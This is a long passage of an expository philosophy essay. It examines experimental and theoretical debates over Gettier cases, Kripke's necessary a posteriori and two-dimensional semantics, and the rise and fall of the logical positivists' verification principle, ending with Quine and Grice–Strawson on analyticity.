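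The largest study, by Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) in *Registered Replication Report*, concerns cases like Henry's. It repeated a 2015 experiment in which Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw told people about Darrel, who correctly identifies a ground squirrel although almost identical prairie dogs surround it. Turri and his colleagues found no significant difference between this story and one without the prairie dogs, and concluded that a threat to a person's judgement makes no difference if it does not mislead him. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues ran the experiment in 19 countries and territories and added two stories, one about a barn among façades and one about a real diamond among fakes. They excluded participants who misunderstood a story or failed other checks, which left about 4,800 of the 9,440 who had started.

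Of the answers they could classify, 57% attributed knowledge in the ordinary versions, 43% in the Gettier versions and 18% when the belief was false. The odds of attributing knowledge were 1.86 times as high in the ordinary versions as in the Gettier versions. The original study had found a difference of about the same size, but with only 98 people in the two groups, it was not statistically significant. Answers varied more between stories than between these two versions. Only 35% said that the woman with the diamond knew what it was, even in the ordinary version, while 60% said that Darrel knew what his squirrel was in the Gettier version.

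These results weaken the claim that people in different cultures disagree about Gettier cases. Hall and colleagues found that answers hardly varied between sites, but they had no sites in South Asia, Africa or Latin America, and most of their participants were white students. It is also unsettled how much philosophical intuitions in general vary between groups. Joshua Knobe has argued that they vary surprisingly little, while Machery and Stich reply in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* that he relied on a selection of studies and that the variation is significant.

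The results also show that many people do not share the philosophers' verdict on every Gettier case. This matters less to Gettier than it might seem, since he needs only one case of justified true belief without knowledge, and people deny knowledge much more often in the hospital story than in the barn story. But the disagreement gives some support to the blog reader mentioned earlier who insisted that people may see knowledge in such cases.

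### Defending the old analysis

A few philosophers accept that Smith knows. In 1991 Crispin Sartwell argued that knowledge is merely true belief. On this view, a gambler whose hunch turns out to be true also knows, which is harder to accept than anything in Gettier's paper.

In a 2003 paper, Brian Weatherson defends the justified true belief analysis on methodological grounds, although he agrees that we have the intuition that Smith does not know. On his view, a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on which of the available meanings picks out a significant, natural category. Justified true belief is simple and useful, and none of its rivals is as neat, so it may be what "knowledge" means even if we misjudge a few unusual cases, just as people who called whales fish were wrong about whales. He offers this as a serious possibility and does not claim to have shown that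 the analysis is true.

Weatherson is right that one intuition need not outweigh everything else. But his argument requires justified true belief to be a more natural category than the one our intuitions pick out, which is doubtful. Justified true belief puts Smith, whose evidence has nothing to do with Brown, in the same category as someone who has just spoken to Brown in Barcelona. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because they had found a better way to classify animals, but nobody has yet shown that we would explain more by counting Smith among those who know.

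Stephen Hetherington argues that knowledge comes in better and worse grades, and that Smith knows, although in a poor and fragile way. This explains why the cases seem odd. In his view, people wrongly infer that Smith fails to know from the fact that he could easily have failed, although someone who almost missed a train still caught it. However, Gettier's reason for denying that Smith knows is that Smith bases his belief on one thing while something unrelated makes it true, and this does not involve what could easily have happened. To answer it, Hetherington has to hold that someone can know something even when their reasons for believing it have no connection with its truth, which gives up much of what people wanted from the justification condition.

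Hetherington also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, where he reports that almost all epistemologists agreed that Gettier had refuted the traditional definition. Gutting's conclusion that the definition works over a large but limited domain is compatible with this, since a definition that works only in most cases is false as an analysis. The claim that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge is accepted but not proved, because the judgement about Smith is not a theorem. A later section examines a survey in which a sizeable minority of philosophers chose "justified true belief", which could put this grade in doubt.

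### Whether there was a tradition to overthrow

For the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, Gettier quoted two books from the previous decade, by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. He added in a footnote that Plato seemed to be considering such a definition in one dialogue and was perhaps accepting it in another. In the first of these, the *Theaetetus*, Socrates ends by rejecting the proposal that knowledge is true belief with an account. Gettier was more careful than the people who often say he overturned a definition that philosophers had accepted since Plato, and than Machery and colleagues, who call it the dominant account for much of the history of Western philosophy.

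Julien Dutant argued in 2015 that the story is a legend, and Plantinga had already joked that Gettier almost seemed to have created a tradition in the act of destroying it. Dutant thinks most earlier philosophers held that knowledge required a mark that only truths can have, such as the clarity of what is self-evident. The lecture notes *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* quote a similar objection, that on the classical conception people gain knowledge by deduction from self-evident premises, so a belief with the right kind of support could not be false. Philosophers had to abandon this conception before Gettier's problem could arise.

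According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, epistemologists have long agreed with Plato at least that luck is incompatible with knowledge. But if justified beliefs can be false, they can also be true by luck, and defining knowledge as justified true belief then conflicts with that view. The agreement about luck therefore does not show that Plato's successors accepted the definition.

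Most of those who have gone back to the earlier texts reject the claim that Gettier refuted an ancient consensus. Philosophers do accept that his paper changed the theory of knowledge, since the search for a fourth condition, reliability theories and "knowledge first" all developed largely in response to it. His argument refutes Chisholm's and Ayer's definitions if Smith does not know. It does not affect philosophers who demanded certainty, because they would have said from the start that Smith had no right to be sure about the Ford.

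## Judging an argument premise by premise: Kripke and the necessary a posteriori

Gettier's refutation rests on one judgement about one kind of case, but Saul Kripke's argument that some necessary truths can be known only through experience has several parts. It combines a short proof in modal logic (the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly"), a claim about how names work, and a discovery in astronomy or chemistry. Some examples also need a premise about which properties a thing could not have lacked. These parts are not equally secure, so we have to check each one separately.

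### What most philosophers assumed

Kant held that the necessary truths are exactly the a priori ones, though he thought that some of them, including those of arithmetic, were synthetic. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s denied that any were synthetic. They reasoned that experience can show that something is so but not that it must be so, and that all we know without experience is how we use our words. They concluded that the necessary, a priori and analytic truths were the same. Scott Soames notes in *Philosophical Significance of Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori* that even Quine's attack on the analytic assumed this. Soames thinks the attack failed to convince people because giving up all three notions at once seemed too much.

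Kripke distinguished necessity from a prioricity in three lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity* (Kripke 1980). The word "might" makes it easy to confuse what is possible with what nobody has ruled out. Someone who says that Goldbach's conjecture might be false means that nobody has proved it. She need not think that the even numbers could have had different properties.

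### Names are not short for descriptions

A rigid designator stands for the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists, and never stands for anything else. "The last great philosopher of antiquity" is not rigid. Kripke supposes that it describes Aristotle, but if Aristotle had died at the age of two, it would have described someone else. The name "Aristotle" is rigid, because if Aristotle had lived but another man had been the last great philosopher of antiquity, the truth of "Aristotle was fond of dogs" would still have depended on whether Aristotle liked dogs, not on whether the other man did.

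Russell thought an ordinary name was short for a description, and philosophers usually attribute a similar view to Frege. Kripke gave three arguments against this view.

- It is true that Aristotle might not have been the last great philosopher of antiquity, but false that Aristotle might not have been Aristotle. If the name and the description meant the same, we could swap them without making a truth false.
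- If the name meant the description, we would know a priori that Aristotle, if he existed, was the last great philosopher of antiquity. But historians could discover that he was not.
- Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that Gödel stole the manuscript. Many people know nothing about Gödel except that he proved this theorem. On the description theory, they have been talking about Schmidt all along, which Kripke thought was plainly wrong.

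A follower of Russell can answer the argument from "might" by giving the description wide scope, so that the sentence says of the last great philosopher of antiquity that he might not have been that. Kripke replied that "Aristotle was fond of dogs" contains no "might" for a description to take scope over, yet we can still ask whether it would have been true in other circumstances. The Russellian can also make the description rigid by adding "actual", as in "the actual last great philosopher of antiquity". Neither move answers the objection that historians could discover that the description is false of Aristotle, or the one based on the Schmidt case.

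The best surviving reply borrows from Kripke's own account of how names refer, in which somebody introduces a name for a thing and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones, each intending to use it for the same thing. A description theorist can then propose that "Gödel" means "the person called 'Gödel' by those from whom I got the name". This gives the right answer about Schmidt. But the description fits Gödel only because a chain of speakers leads back to him, so the chain seems to be what determines whom the name refers to.

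Kripke's account has a gap too. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and that Europeans came to use it for the island by mistake, although they meant to use it as others did. Kripke claimed only to offer a better picture than the description theory, not a full set of conditions for reference. Philosophers generally accept that ordinary names are rigid and do not abbreviate the descriptions speakers associate with them. They still dispute how a name gets and keeps its reference, though the chain account is widely used. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), for instance, assumes it when asking what the outputs of neural networks refer to.

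### The necessity of identity

In 1947 Ruth Barcan, later Ruth Barcan Marcus, proved that if x and y are the same thing, they are necessarily the same thing. Quine simplified the proof in 1953, and Kripke made it famous with a short version in *Identity and Necessity* (1971). With □ for "necessarily", it runs:

1. ∀x □(x = x). Everything is necessarily identical to itself.
2. ∀x∀y(x = y → (Fx → Fy)). If x and y are one thing, whatever is true of x is true of y.
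3. ∀x∀y(x = y → (□(x = x) → □(x = y))). This applies line 2 to the property of being necessarily identical to x.
4. ∀x∀y(x = y → □(x = y)). This follows from lines 1 and 3.

(The proof sets aside situations in which the thing does not exist.)

Line 4 is about things, not words, but it follows that a true sentence "a = b" is necessary if both terms are rigid. If one of them is not rigid, the sentence may be contingent. The number of planets is eight, but there might have been nine, in which case "the number of planets" would have stood for a different number. This does not conflict with line 4, since the number eight itself could not have been the number nine.

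Allan Gibbard denied line 4 in 1975. In his example, a sculptor makes the two halves of a clay statue separately and sticks them together, which brings a new lump of clay and a new statue into existence at the same moment. Later she smashes the statue to bits, and both cease to exist. Gibbard called the lump Lumpl and the statue Goliath. They consist of the same clay and are in the same place throughout their existence, so he concluded that they are one thing. But if the sculptor had squeezed the wet clay into a ball, Lumpl would have survived and Goliath would not, so in his view Lumpl is Goliath but might not have been.

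To say this, Gibbard has to reject line 3. He holds that "is necessarily identical to x" does not pick out a property that a thing has regardless of what we call it, because what a thing could survive depends on whether we have named it as a lump or as a statue. Kripke finds it bizarre that anyone could doubt line 2, but he handles some supposed counterexamples to it similarly, by arguing that the phrase in question expresses no genuine property. The alternative is that the statue and the lump are two objects made of exactly the same atoms, which many people find just as hard to believe.

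The proof is valid, and the claim that all identity is necessary is a majority view. Gibbard's objection does little to undermine Kripke's best-known example, because on Gibbard's account a true identity statement is still necessary when both names are for the same kind of thing, such as a planet.

### From the planet to water and the table

Ancient astronomers called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus. The argument is:

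1. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then necessarily Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
3. So necessarily Hesperus is Phosphorus.

We know the first premise a priori, from line 4 and the rigidity of names. People learned the second by observing the sky, and apparently could not have learned it any other way. So the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is both necessary and a posteriori.

Many people still feel that Hesperus might have turned out to be something else. On Kripke's explanation, they are imagining a situation in which people see a different object in the evening, perhaps Mars, and call it "Hesperus". That is possible, but those people would be using our word for another thing, and Venus would still be identical to itself.

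Some philosophers accept everything Kripke says about names and for that reason reject his example "Hesperus is Phosphorus". If a name contributes only the thing it stands for to a sentence's meaning, then "Hesperus is Phosphorus" says the same as "Hesperus is Hesperus", which we know a priori. On this view, astronomers discovered that the two names stand for one planet, which is contingent because people could have used the names differently. Soames holds this view, so he prefers examples in which a thing has a property necessarily but we can learn that it does only by observation.

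In Kripke's table example, someone points to a wooden table and asks whether that very table could have been made from ice. Kripke thought not, since a carpenter who had used ice would have made a different table, however similar it looked. We have to examine the table to find out that its maker used wood. The argument has the same form as before, with "this table was not made from ice" in place of "Hesperus is Phosphorus". But the first premise now depends on the further premise that a thing could not have been made from entirely different material, rather than following from the necessity of identity.

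"Water is H₂O" also needs an extra premise. If "water" and "H₂O" are both rigid names for the same substance, then line 4 applies and water is necessarily H₂O. But "H₂O" also describes the substance as consisting of molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. To conclude that water necessarily has this composition, we need the premise that a substance could not have had a different composition.

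### Where the essences come from

An essential property of a thing is one it could not have existed without. Kripke's readers often took him to have shown that science discovers such properties, and that this follows from the way names refer. Nathan Salmon argued in 1979, and in his book *Reference and Essence* (1981), that it does not follow from the way names refer.

His criticism is easiest to see in Kripke's footnote about tables. Suppose a carpenter makes table B from one block of wood, and we ask whether he could have made that very table from another. If he had used both blocks, he would have made two tables, B from the first and D from the second. Two distinct things could not have been one thing, so D could not have been B. To conclude that no table made from the second block could have been B, we must also assume that any table made from that block would have been D, even if the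 carpenter had never touched the first. That assumption is a claim about what makes a table the one it is, and it does not follow from any theory of names.

In his 1980 preface, Kripke conceded that he now saw problems in the footnote. He thought Salmon's version made the argument weaker than it needed to be, and added that he had never meant to prove rigorously from the theory of reference alone that things have essences. Salmon's point still applies to water. According to the theory of reference, "water" stands for the same substance in every possible situation, and chemistry identifies what that substance is made of in the actual world. Neither implies that the same substance must always be made of the same molecules.

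Alan Sidelle accepted in *Necessity, Essence, and Individuation* (1989) that we can learn some necessary truths only from experience, but he thought their necessity came from our conventions. On his view, we have adopted a rule that nothing counts as water in any situation unless it shares the chemical structure of the stuff in our lakes, and chemists discover what that structure is. So the first premise of each argument is analytic, and the second is an ordinary contingent discovery or depends on one.

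Heavy water gives this some support. It contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, instead of ordinary hydrogen, and freezes at nearly 4 °C. Chemists know how it differs from ordinary water, but whether it is the same substance seems to depend on which differences we treat as important.

Sidelle's critics reply that a rule can determine which stuff we call "water", but not what that stuff could have been made of. The lakes would have contained the same stuff even if we had used the word differently. Sidelle answers that, apart from our rules for counting something as the same stuff, there is no fact about which changes it could survive. This makes the boundaries between things depend partly on people, although there were lakes long before there were people. He can say that our present rules apply to the past, but that will not satisfy someone who thinks nature comes already divided into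 kinds.

The claim that science discovers essences is disputed. It may be true, but anyone who holds it has to defend the extra premise directly, usually by appealing to judgements like Kripke's about the table.

### One set of possibilities, considered in two ways

Two-dimensional semantics is a way of accepting Kripke's examples without positing a second kind of possibility. Its advocates hold that there is one set of possible situations, each of which we can describe in two ways. There may seem to be two kinds of possibility if "water is not H₂O" is impossible but we can't rule it out a priori. The wider kind would cover whatever we can coherently conceive, and the narrower kind would cover what could really have happened.

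Evans gave an early form of the idea in 1979, when he introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. We then know a priori that if exactly one person invented the zip, Julius did. But someone else might have been the only inventor, so the sentence is contingent. Evans called this contingency superficial because the sentence, as we use it, is true however the world turns out to be. Frank Jackson and David Chalmers later developed the distinction into a general theory of meaning.

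Chalmers (2004) explains it by asking us to consider a situation first as actual, supposing that things really are that way, and then as counterfactual, holding the real world fixed and asking how things would have been. In one of his examples, the bright object in the evening sky is a satellite of the earth, and Venus is bright only in the morning. The other situation below comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined that the clear liquid in the lakes had a different composition, XYZ.

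| Situation | Sentence | Considered as actual | Considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus is bright in the evening and the morning | Hesperus is Phosphorus | True | True |
| A satellite is bright in the evening, Venus in the morning | Hesperus is Phosphorus | False: "Hesperus" stands for the satellite | True: both names stand for Venus |
| The lakes contain H₂O | Water is H₂O | True | True |
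| The lakes contain XYZ | Water is H₂O | False: "water" stands for XYZ | True: "water" stands for H₂O |

A sentence is necessary if it is true in every situation considered as counterfactual. Chalmers proposes that it is a priori if it is true in every situation considered as actual. By these definitions, both sentences in the table are necessary but not a priori, as Kripke said they should be. The situation with XYZ in the lakes is possible, and it is the one we have in mind when we think that water might have turned out not to be H₂O. So we don't need a further set of situations that are conceivable but impossible. Jackson adds that someone who knew that the stuff in the lakes is H₂O could work out that water is H₂O from her understanding of the word "water".

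A reader in the LessWrong thread *Settled questions in philosophy* complained that the theory's whole purpose was to let philosophers pay lip service to Kripke while ignoring him. The complaint is unfair about sentences, since the theory agrees with Kripke about which are necessary and which are a posteriori. It is fairer about essences, because on Jackson's account the contingent facts and the meanings of our words account for every necessity.

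Soames is the best-known critic, chiefly in *Reference and Description* (2005). He objects, among other things, that the theory brings back the description theory of names. If "Gödel" stands, in a world considered as actual, for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic there, Kripke's story about Schmidt refutes the theory again. Chalmers answers that the theory needs no such description, because the name's reference depends on how a speaker would use it on learning that things were a certain way. A speaker who learned about Schmidt would go on using "Gödel" for the thief. This answer works, but speakers who know different things may react differently, so it describes something closer to one person's way of thinking than to a meaning all speakers share.

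Another objection concerns belief reports. Suppose that what a person believes depends only on how the sentence expressing the belief behaves in situations considered as actual. In the situation with the satellite, Mary sees the satellite and says "Hesperus is visible in the evening", so we should report that she believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening. But when we consider the situation as counterfactual, "Hesperus" stands for Venus, which is not visible there in the evening. We would have to conclude that Mary is mistaken, though she is not. Chalmers responds by requiring that Mary's belief also be about the same object as the report, so she no longer counts as believing anything about Hesperus. Belief reports then depend on both columns of the table, which makes the theory less simple than it first appeared.

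The deeper disagreement is about whether the two ways of describing a situation can account for every necessary truth we know from experience. Soames thinks they cannot. He thinks we can coherently conceive of impossible states of the world, such as one in which this very table is made of ice. Advocates of the theory answer that we are then conceiving of a different table, made of ice and standing in the same spot.

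Chalmers uses the theory to argue that consciousness is not physical. He says we can conceive of creatures that are physically just like us but not conscious, and that such creatures must therefore be possible. *The two-dimensional argument against materialism and its semantic premise* describes the most influential criticism of this last step. Critics say he has not justified the assumption that a necessary truth can be a posteriori only if one of its terms picks out its object by a contingent feature, as "Hesperus" does by the planet's place in the evening sky. Venus and water fit the assumption, but two examples do not rule out exceptions.

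We can accept that some true sentences are both necessary and a posteriori, because both sides of this dispute agree on it. Chalmers himself reports that most analytic philosophers accept Kripke's arguments against Kant's claim. Even someone who doubts Kripke's account of names can find examples with the word "actually". Suppose it rained in Lisbon this morning. The sentence "It actually rained in Lisbon this morning" is about the real world, so it is true in every situation considered as counterfactual, but nobody could know it without evidence about the weather. The example has nothing to do with the nature of rain, which also shows how weak the accepted claim is.

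### Asking people about Gödel

The story about Schmidt has become a test case for how far philosophers may rely on their own judgements. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) gave it to 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all in English. In the story, John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. The students were asked whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about the person who really proved it or the person who got hold of the manuscript. They answered two versions and got one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The Western students scored 1.13 out of 2 on average, and the Chinese students 0.63. Two other stories, based on Kripke's suggestion that Jonah may have been a real man about whom the Bible's account is false, produced no significant difference (1.23 for the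 Western students and 1.32 for the Chinese students).

Critics objected that "talking about" could mean what John has in mind, which Kripke distinguishes from what the name stands for. When later researchers reworded the question to avoid a related ambiguity about whose point of view it asked for, more people in both groups agreed with Kripke. The difference has not disappeared. Across the studies that kept the original design, 55% of Westerners' answers and 36% of East Asians' answers agreed with Kripke. Results vary a good deal between studies for reasons nobody has identified, and at least one attempt to repeat the experiment found no difference. The Western figure is also a problem for philosophers who assumed that nearly everyone shared Kripke's judgement.

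Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, argued that researchers should test how people use names instead of asking for their opinions about reference. They had participants produce sentences, and concluded that the results counted decisively against classical description theories. But Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* (forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), question the stories that all these experiments rely on. They replaced the names with words for tools and games, such as "magnometer", for an instrument that people wrongly believe measures magnetic fields. Such words presumably refer through a tool's function or a game's rules, so few people should have given the answer that supposedly supports Kripke. In an experiment with 1,193 British participants, a clear majority gave it in 10 of the 12 new stories.

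Toorman and Haukioja suspect that participants may be repeating what the story told them, though they do not claim to have shown this. Their results are less damaging to the 2004 story than to some of the others. In that story, 74% of their participants gave Kripke's answer for the name, but only 49% did for a tool and 31% for a game. So the answers do seem to depend partly on the story being about a name, even if many of them have another source.

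In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues conclude that philosophers should stop drawing philosophical conclusions from theories of reference, because the intuitions behind those theories vary. This would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to derive essences from the way names refer, but Salmon's criticism had already undermined that hope. The only premise about names that the Hesperus argument needs is that they are rigid, and the Schmidt story does not test this. Someone who thinks that John is talking about Schmidt when he says "Gödel" can still hold that the name, as John uses it, stands for Schmidt in every possible situation, including those in which Schmidt never studied mathematics.

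## Judging whether a position is dead: the verification principle

The logical positivists, who held that every necessary truth is analytic, are better known for their verification principle, which says that a sentence makes no claim if it is neither analytic nor testable by experience. The principle took several forms, and the arguments that defeated some of them do not affect the others. Even so, philosophers often cite its collapse to show that their subject at least gets rid of mistakes.

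### What the positivists wanted to exclude

In 1922 Moritz Schlick, who had trained as a physicist under Max Planck, became a professor in Vienna. The discussion group that formed around him, the Vienna Circle, included the philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap and the economist Otto Neurath. A. J. Ayer, a young Oxford philosopher, attended its meetings for a few months in 1933. His German was poor, but he learned enough about the group's ideas to write *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936), which made them famous in the English-speaking world.

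Ayer wrote that a sentence is factually significant to someone only if that person knows what observations would lead him to accept or reject it. Nobody has to be able to make the observations yet. In 1936 no rocket could reach the far side of the moon, but Ayer counted "There are mountains on the far side of the moon" as meaningful because he knew what observations would settle it. He could think of no observation that would help to decide whether the philosopher F. H. Bradley was right that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress".

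The positivists concluded that Bradley's remark was empty rather than false, and that its denial was equally empty. For the same reason, they rejected both "God created the world" and the atheist's reply. They disagreed about ethics. Schlick wanted to make it an empirical study, while Carnap and Ayer held that "Stealing is wrong" gives no information and is used only to express disapproval or discourage stealing. According to Passmore's *Logical Positivism* (1967), Neurath also had a political motive for rejecting traditional metaphysics, which he saw as a tool of reactionaries.

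### Conclusive tests exclude science

Friedrich Waismann, another member of the Circle, wrote in 1930 that a statement has no meaning unless we can verify it conclusively. By this standard, every law of nature is meaningless. However many pieces of metal we heat, our observations do not entail that all metals expand when heated, because an untested piece might not expand.

Schlick replied that laws are rules for inferring one observation from another, not statements. Neurath and Carnap objected that scientists try to show that laws are false, which makes no sense for a rule. Carnap added that even "There is a table in the room" goes beyond any set of experiences, since it has endless consequences for what we would see and feel.

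If a statement must instead be conclusively falsifiable to be meaningful, the law about metals qualifies, because one piece that failed to expand would refute it. But "There is a red swan" does not qualify, because no finite number of white swans can refute it, while its denial, "No swan is red", does. This is a problem because a sentence and its denial should be meaningful or meaningless together.

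One version of the verification principle is that a statement is meaningful if we can conclusively verify or falsify it. University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes, gives Scott Soames's objections to this version. Consider "Every poison has an antidote". To verify it, we would have to check every poison, and to falsify it, we would have to show that no substance is an antidote to some particular poison. The notes also mention "Most ravens are black" and statements about electrons. Philosophers accept that requiring conclusive tests excludes large parts of science, and the positivists themselves were among the first to see this.

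### Ayer's two weaker criteria

Ayer therefore required only that observations be relevant to a statement. An observation sentence, such as "This page is white", reports an actual or possible observation. In 1936 he counted a statement as factual if, together with other premises, it yields an observation sentence that those premises do not yield alone. "All metals expand when heated" passes because, with the premise that someone is heating this piece of metal, it yields "This piece expands".

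Almost everything else passes too. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" passes because, together with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this page is white", it entails "This page is white", which the added premise does not entail alone. The same trick works for any sentence that is not analytic, as Isaiah Berlin pointed out within a few years. Ayer could not block it by replying that nonsense cannot serve as a premise, because his criterion was supposed to tell us which sentences are nonsense.

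In the second edition (1946), Ayer restricted the extra premises. A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if, together with observation sentences, it entails another observation sentence that does not follow from them alone. It is indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that does not follow from those premises alone, and each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. The definition avoids circularity by starting with observation sentences and working outwards.

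Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a review of barely two pages, showed that the restriction fails. The logician Alonzo Church needed only three observation sentences, none of which entails another. Suppose they are:

- p: The cup is blue.
- q: The clock is ticking.
- r: The window is open.

Let s be any sentence at all, and write ∨ for "or". Church constructed a compound sentence, which we can call M:

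(¬p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬s)

1. Add p to M. This rules out the first half, so the second half holds, and r follows. Since p alone does not entail r, M is directly verifiable.
2. Now add s to M instead. This rules out the second half, so the first half holds, and q follows.
3. If M alone does not entail q, then s is indirectly verifiable, because the only extra premise in step 2 was M.
4. If M alone does entail q, then so does each half of it, including r ∧ ¬s. So ¬s together with r yields q, which r alone does not. Then ¬s is directly verifiable.

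So for any sentence, either it or its negation counts as meaningful. If s is "The Absolute is lazy", step 3 presumably applies, since an open window and an Absolute that is not lazy do not entail that a clock is ticking. But step 4 would have been just as bad for Ayer, because he held that the negation of nonsense is also nonsense. It has been proved that neither of his criteria excludes what he wanted to exclude.

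### Hempel's survey

Carl Hempel, who had belonged to an allied group in Berlin, reviewed these attempts in *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950) and noticed an even simpler problem. "This page is white and the Absolute is lazy" entails "This page is white", so it counts as verifiable, and we can attach any nonsense to a good sentence in this way. R. Brown and J. Watling proposed also requiring each part of a compound sentence to contribute something to what we can verify.

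Hempel preferred an approach that Carnap had begun in the 1930s. We build a formal language whose basic words all stand for observable things and properties, and count a sentence as meaningful if we can translate it into that language, rather than testing sentences one at a time. "The Absolute" is not in the vocabulary, so combining sentences cannot introduce it. The grammar also ensures that the negation of any meaningful sentence is meaningful.

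This moves the problem to the vocabulary. According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, neither Carnap nor Hempel adequately explained what makes a property observable when nobody has ever observed it. Physics also uses terms that we cannot define by observations, such as "gravitational potential". Hempel allowed such terms by admitting whole theories, in which only some sentences need a direct connection with observation. But someone can add a sentence about the Absolute to such a theory without changing its predictions.

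In *Empiricist Criteria of Cognitive Significance*, a revised version of his survey, Hempel concluded that significance belongs to whole systems of statements rather than single sentences. He held that it comes in degrees, depending on such things as how clear the system is and how much it predicts. This is a sensible way to compare theories, but it cannot do what the positivists had wanted, because a low score does not make a theological system meaningless.

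### Applying the principle to itself

The verification principle does not seem to be analytic, and it is hard to think of an observation that would test it. If it is neither analytic nor testable, it makes no claim by its own standard.

A positivist can answer that the principle is either empirical or true by definition. If it describes how people give sentences meaning in science and everyday life, as Schlick thought, it is an empirical claim. The evidence is against that claim, since people have understood "God created the world" well enough to argue about it for centuries. If the principle is true by definition, the definition is not the usual one, and metaphysicians need not adopt it.

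A different reply is that a criterion need not belong to the class it marks out. The principle that every event has a cause, for example, is not a statement about one thing causing another. This is true, but the positivists had claimed that *every* statement is either analytic or testable. If their own principle is an exception, a metaphysician can ask why there can't be others.

Carnap had the best answer to the objection that the verification principle fails its own test. *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) treats requirements of this kind as ways of restricting a language for science. One option is to admit only testable sentences, those for which we know a procedure that would give evidence for or against them. A more liberal option is to admit every confirmable sentence, for which we need to know only what the evidence would be. On this view, the principle is a proposal about which language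 to use. It is neither true nor false, and we judge it by its usefulness, so the objection no longer applies.

Passmore called this an uneasy conclusion, because metaphysicians can decline the proposal. Carnap came to describe the proposal as an "explication", which replaces a vague notion with a more exact one for some purpose. The reply succeeds against the charge of self-refutation, but Carnap can no longer say that metaphysics is nonsense, only that a language designed for science has no place for it. Metaphysicians still have to explain how to tell their sentences from ones they would call gibberish.

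Philosophers accept that the verification principle is not a true statement about meaning. They disagree about whether it is worth adopting as a proposal, and the answer depends on what the language it would govern is for.

### Quine's two dogmas

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. O. Quine attacked two assumptions on which the verification principle relied. The first was that analytic and synthetic truths are sharply distinct. The positivists needed this distinction to exempt logic and mathematics from testing. The second was that each meaningful statement is equivalent to some statement about immediate experience.

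He had no objection to "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". His problem was with "No bachelor is married". We can turn it into a truth of logic by replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but only if the two expressions mean the same. Quine looked for an account of sameness of meaning that did not already rely on the notion of analyticity, and rejected those he found:

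- **Definitions.** A dictionary reports that two expressions mean the same, so it cannot explain what this consists in. The exception is a new abbreviation that somebody introduces explicitly.
- **Substitution.** Perhaps two expressions mean the same if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true. But every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. In a language without words such as "necessarily", we can swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" everywhere, although they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" separates them, but Quine thought we understand that word only through "analytic".
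- **Rules.** Carnap could list the analytic sentences of a language he had constructed. Quine replied that such a list does not explain what its members have in common, much as Field later complained about Tarski's list of what names refer to.

Kripke's work offers a way to understand "necessarily" without "analytic", but the argument from substitution still fails, because "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" can be substituted for each other even after "necessarily", yet few would call "Hesperus is Phosphorus" analytic.

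Quine's main target under the second heading was Carnap's 1928 book, the most serious attempt to build the language of science out of immediate experience. Carnap represented points of space and time by sets of four numbers and assigned sensory qualities, such as colours, to them. Quine thought this ingenious, but objected that Carnap had never said how to translate "quality q is at point x, y, z, t" back into the language of experience.

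Quine thought the failure was inevitable because we can test our statements against experience only together. In the early nineteenth century astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions, they looked for another planet and found none, and eventually Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. In each case the observations conflicted with the combination of the laws and the list of planets, and did not determine which to change. Quine held that we could keep any statement if we changed enough others, and that no statement is immune to revision, mentioning a proposal to give up the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics. If he is right, statements differ only in how reluctant we are to give them up,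 and there is no sharp boundary between physics and speculative metaphysics.

### Grice and Strawson's reply

Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson answered Quine in their 1956 paper "In Defense of a Dogma". They argued that people who have learned the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them to new examples, so they are presumably drawing some distinction, even if nobody can define it. They also argued that if "means the same" made no sense, it would make no sense to ask what a sentence means either, and Quine had not meant to go that far.

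They illustrated the distinction with two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says the child understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe it, but a remarkable enough child could convince us. If someone says the child is an adult, we don't know what would convince us. We ask what he means, and if he insists that he is using the words as we do, we conclude that he hasn't understood them.

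Quine claimed that we can revise any statement. Grice and Strawson replied that we can give up a sentence either because we have changed our minds about the facts or because we have begun to use its words differently. If people start saying "Some bachelors are married" because "bachelor" now means anyone who lives alone, they have not discovered anything about bachelors.

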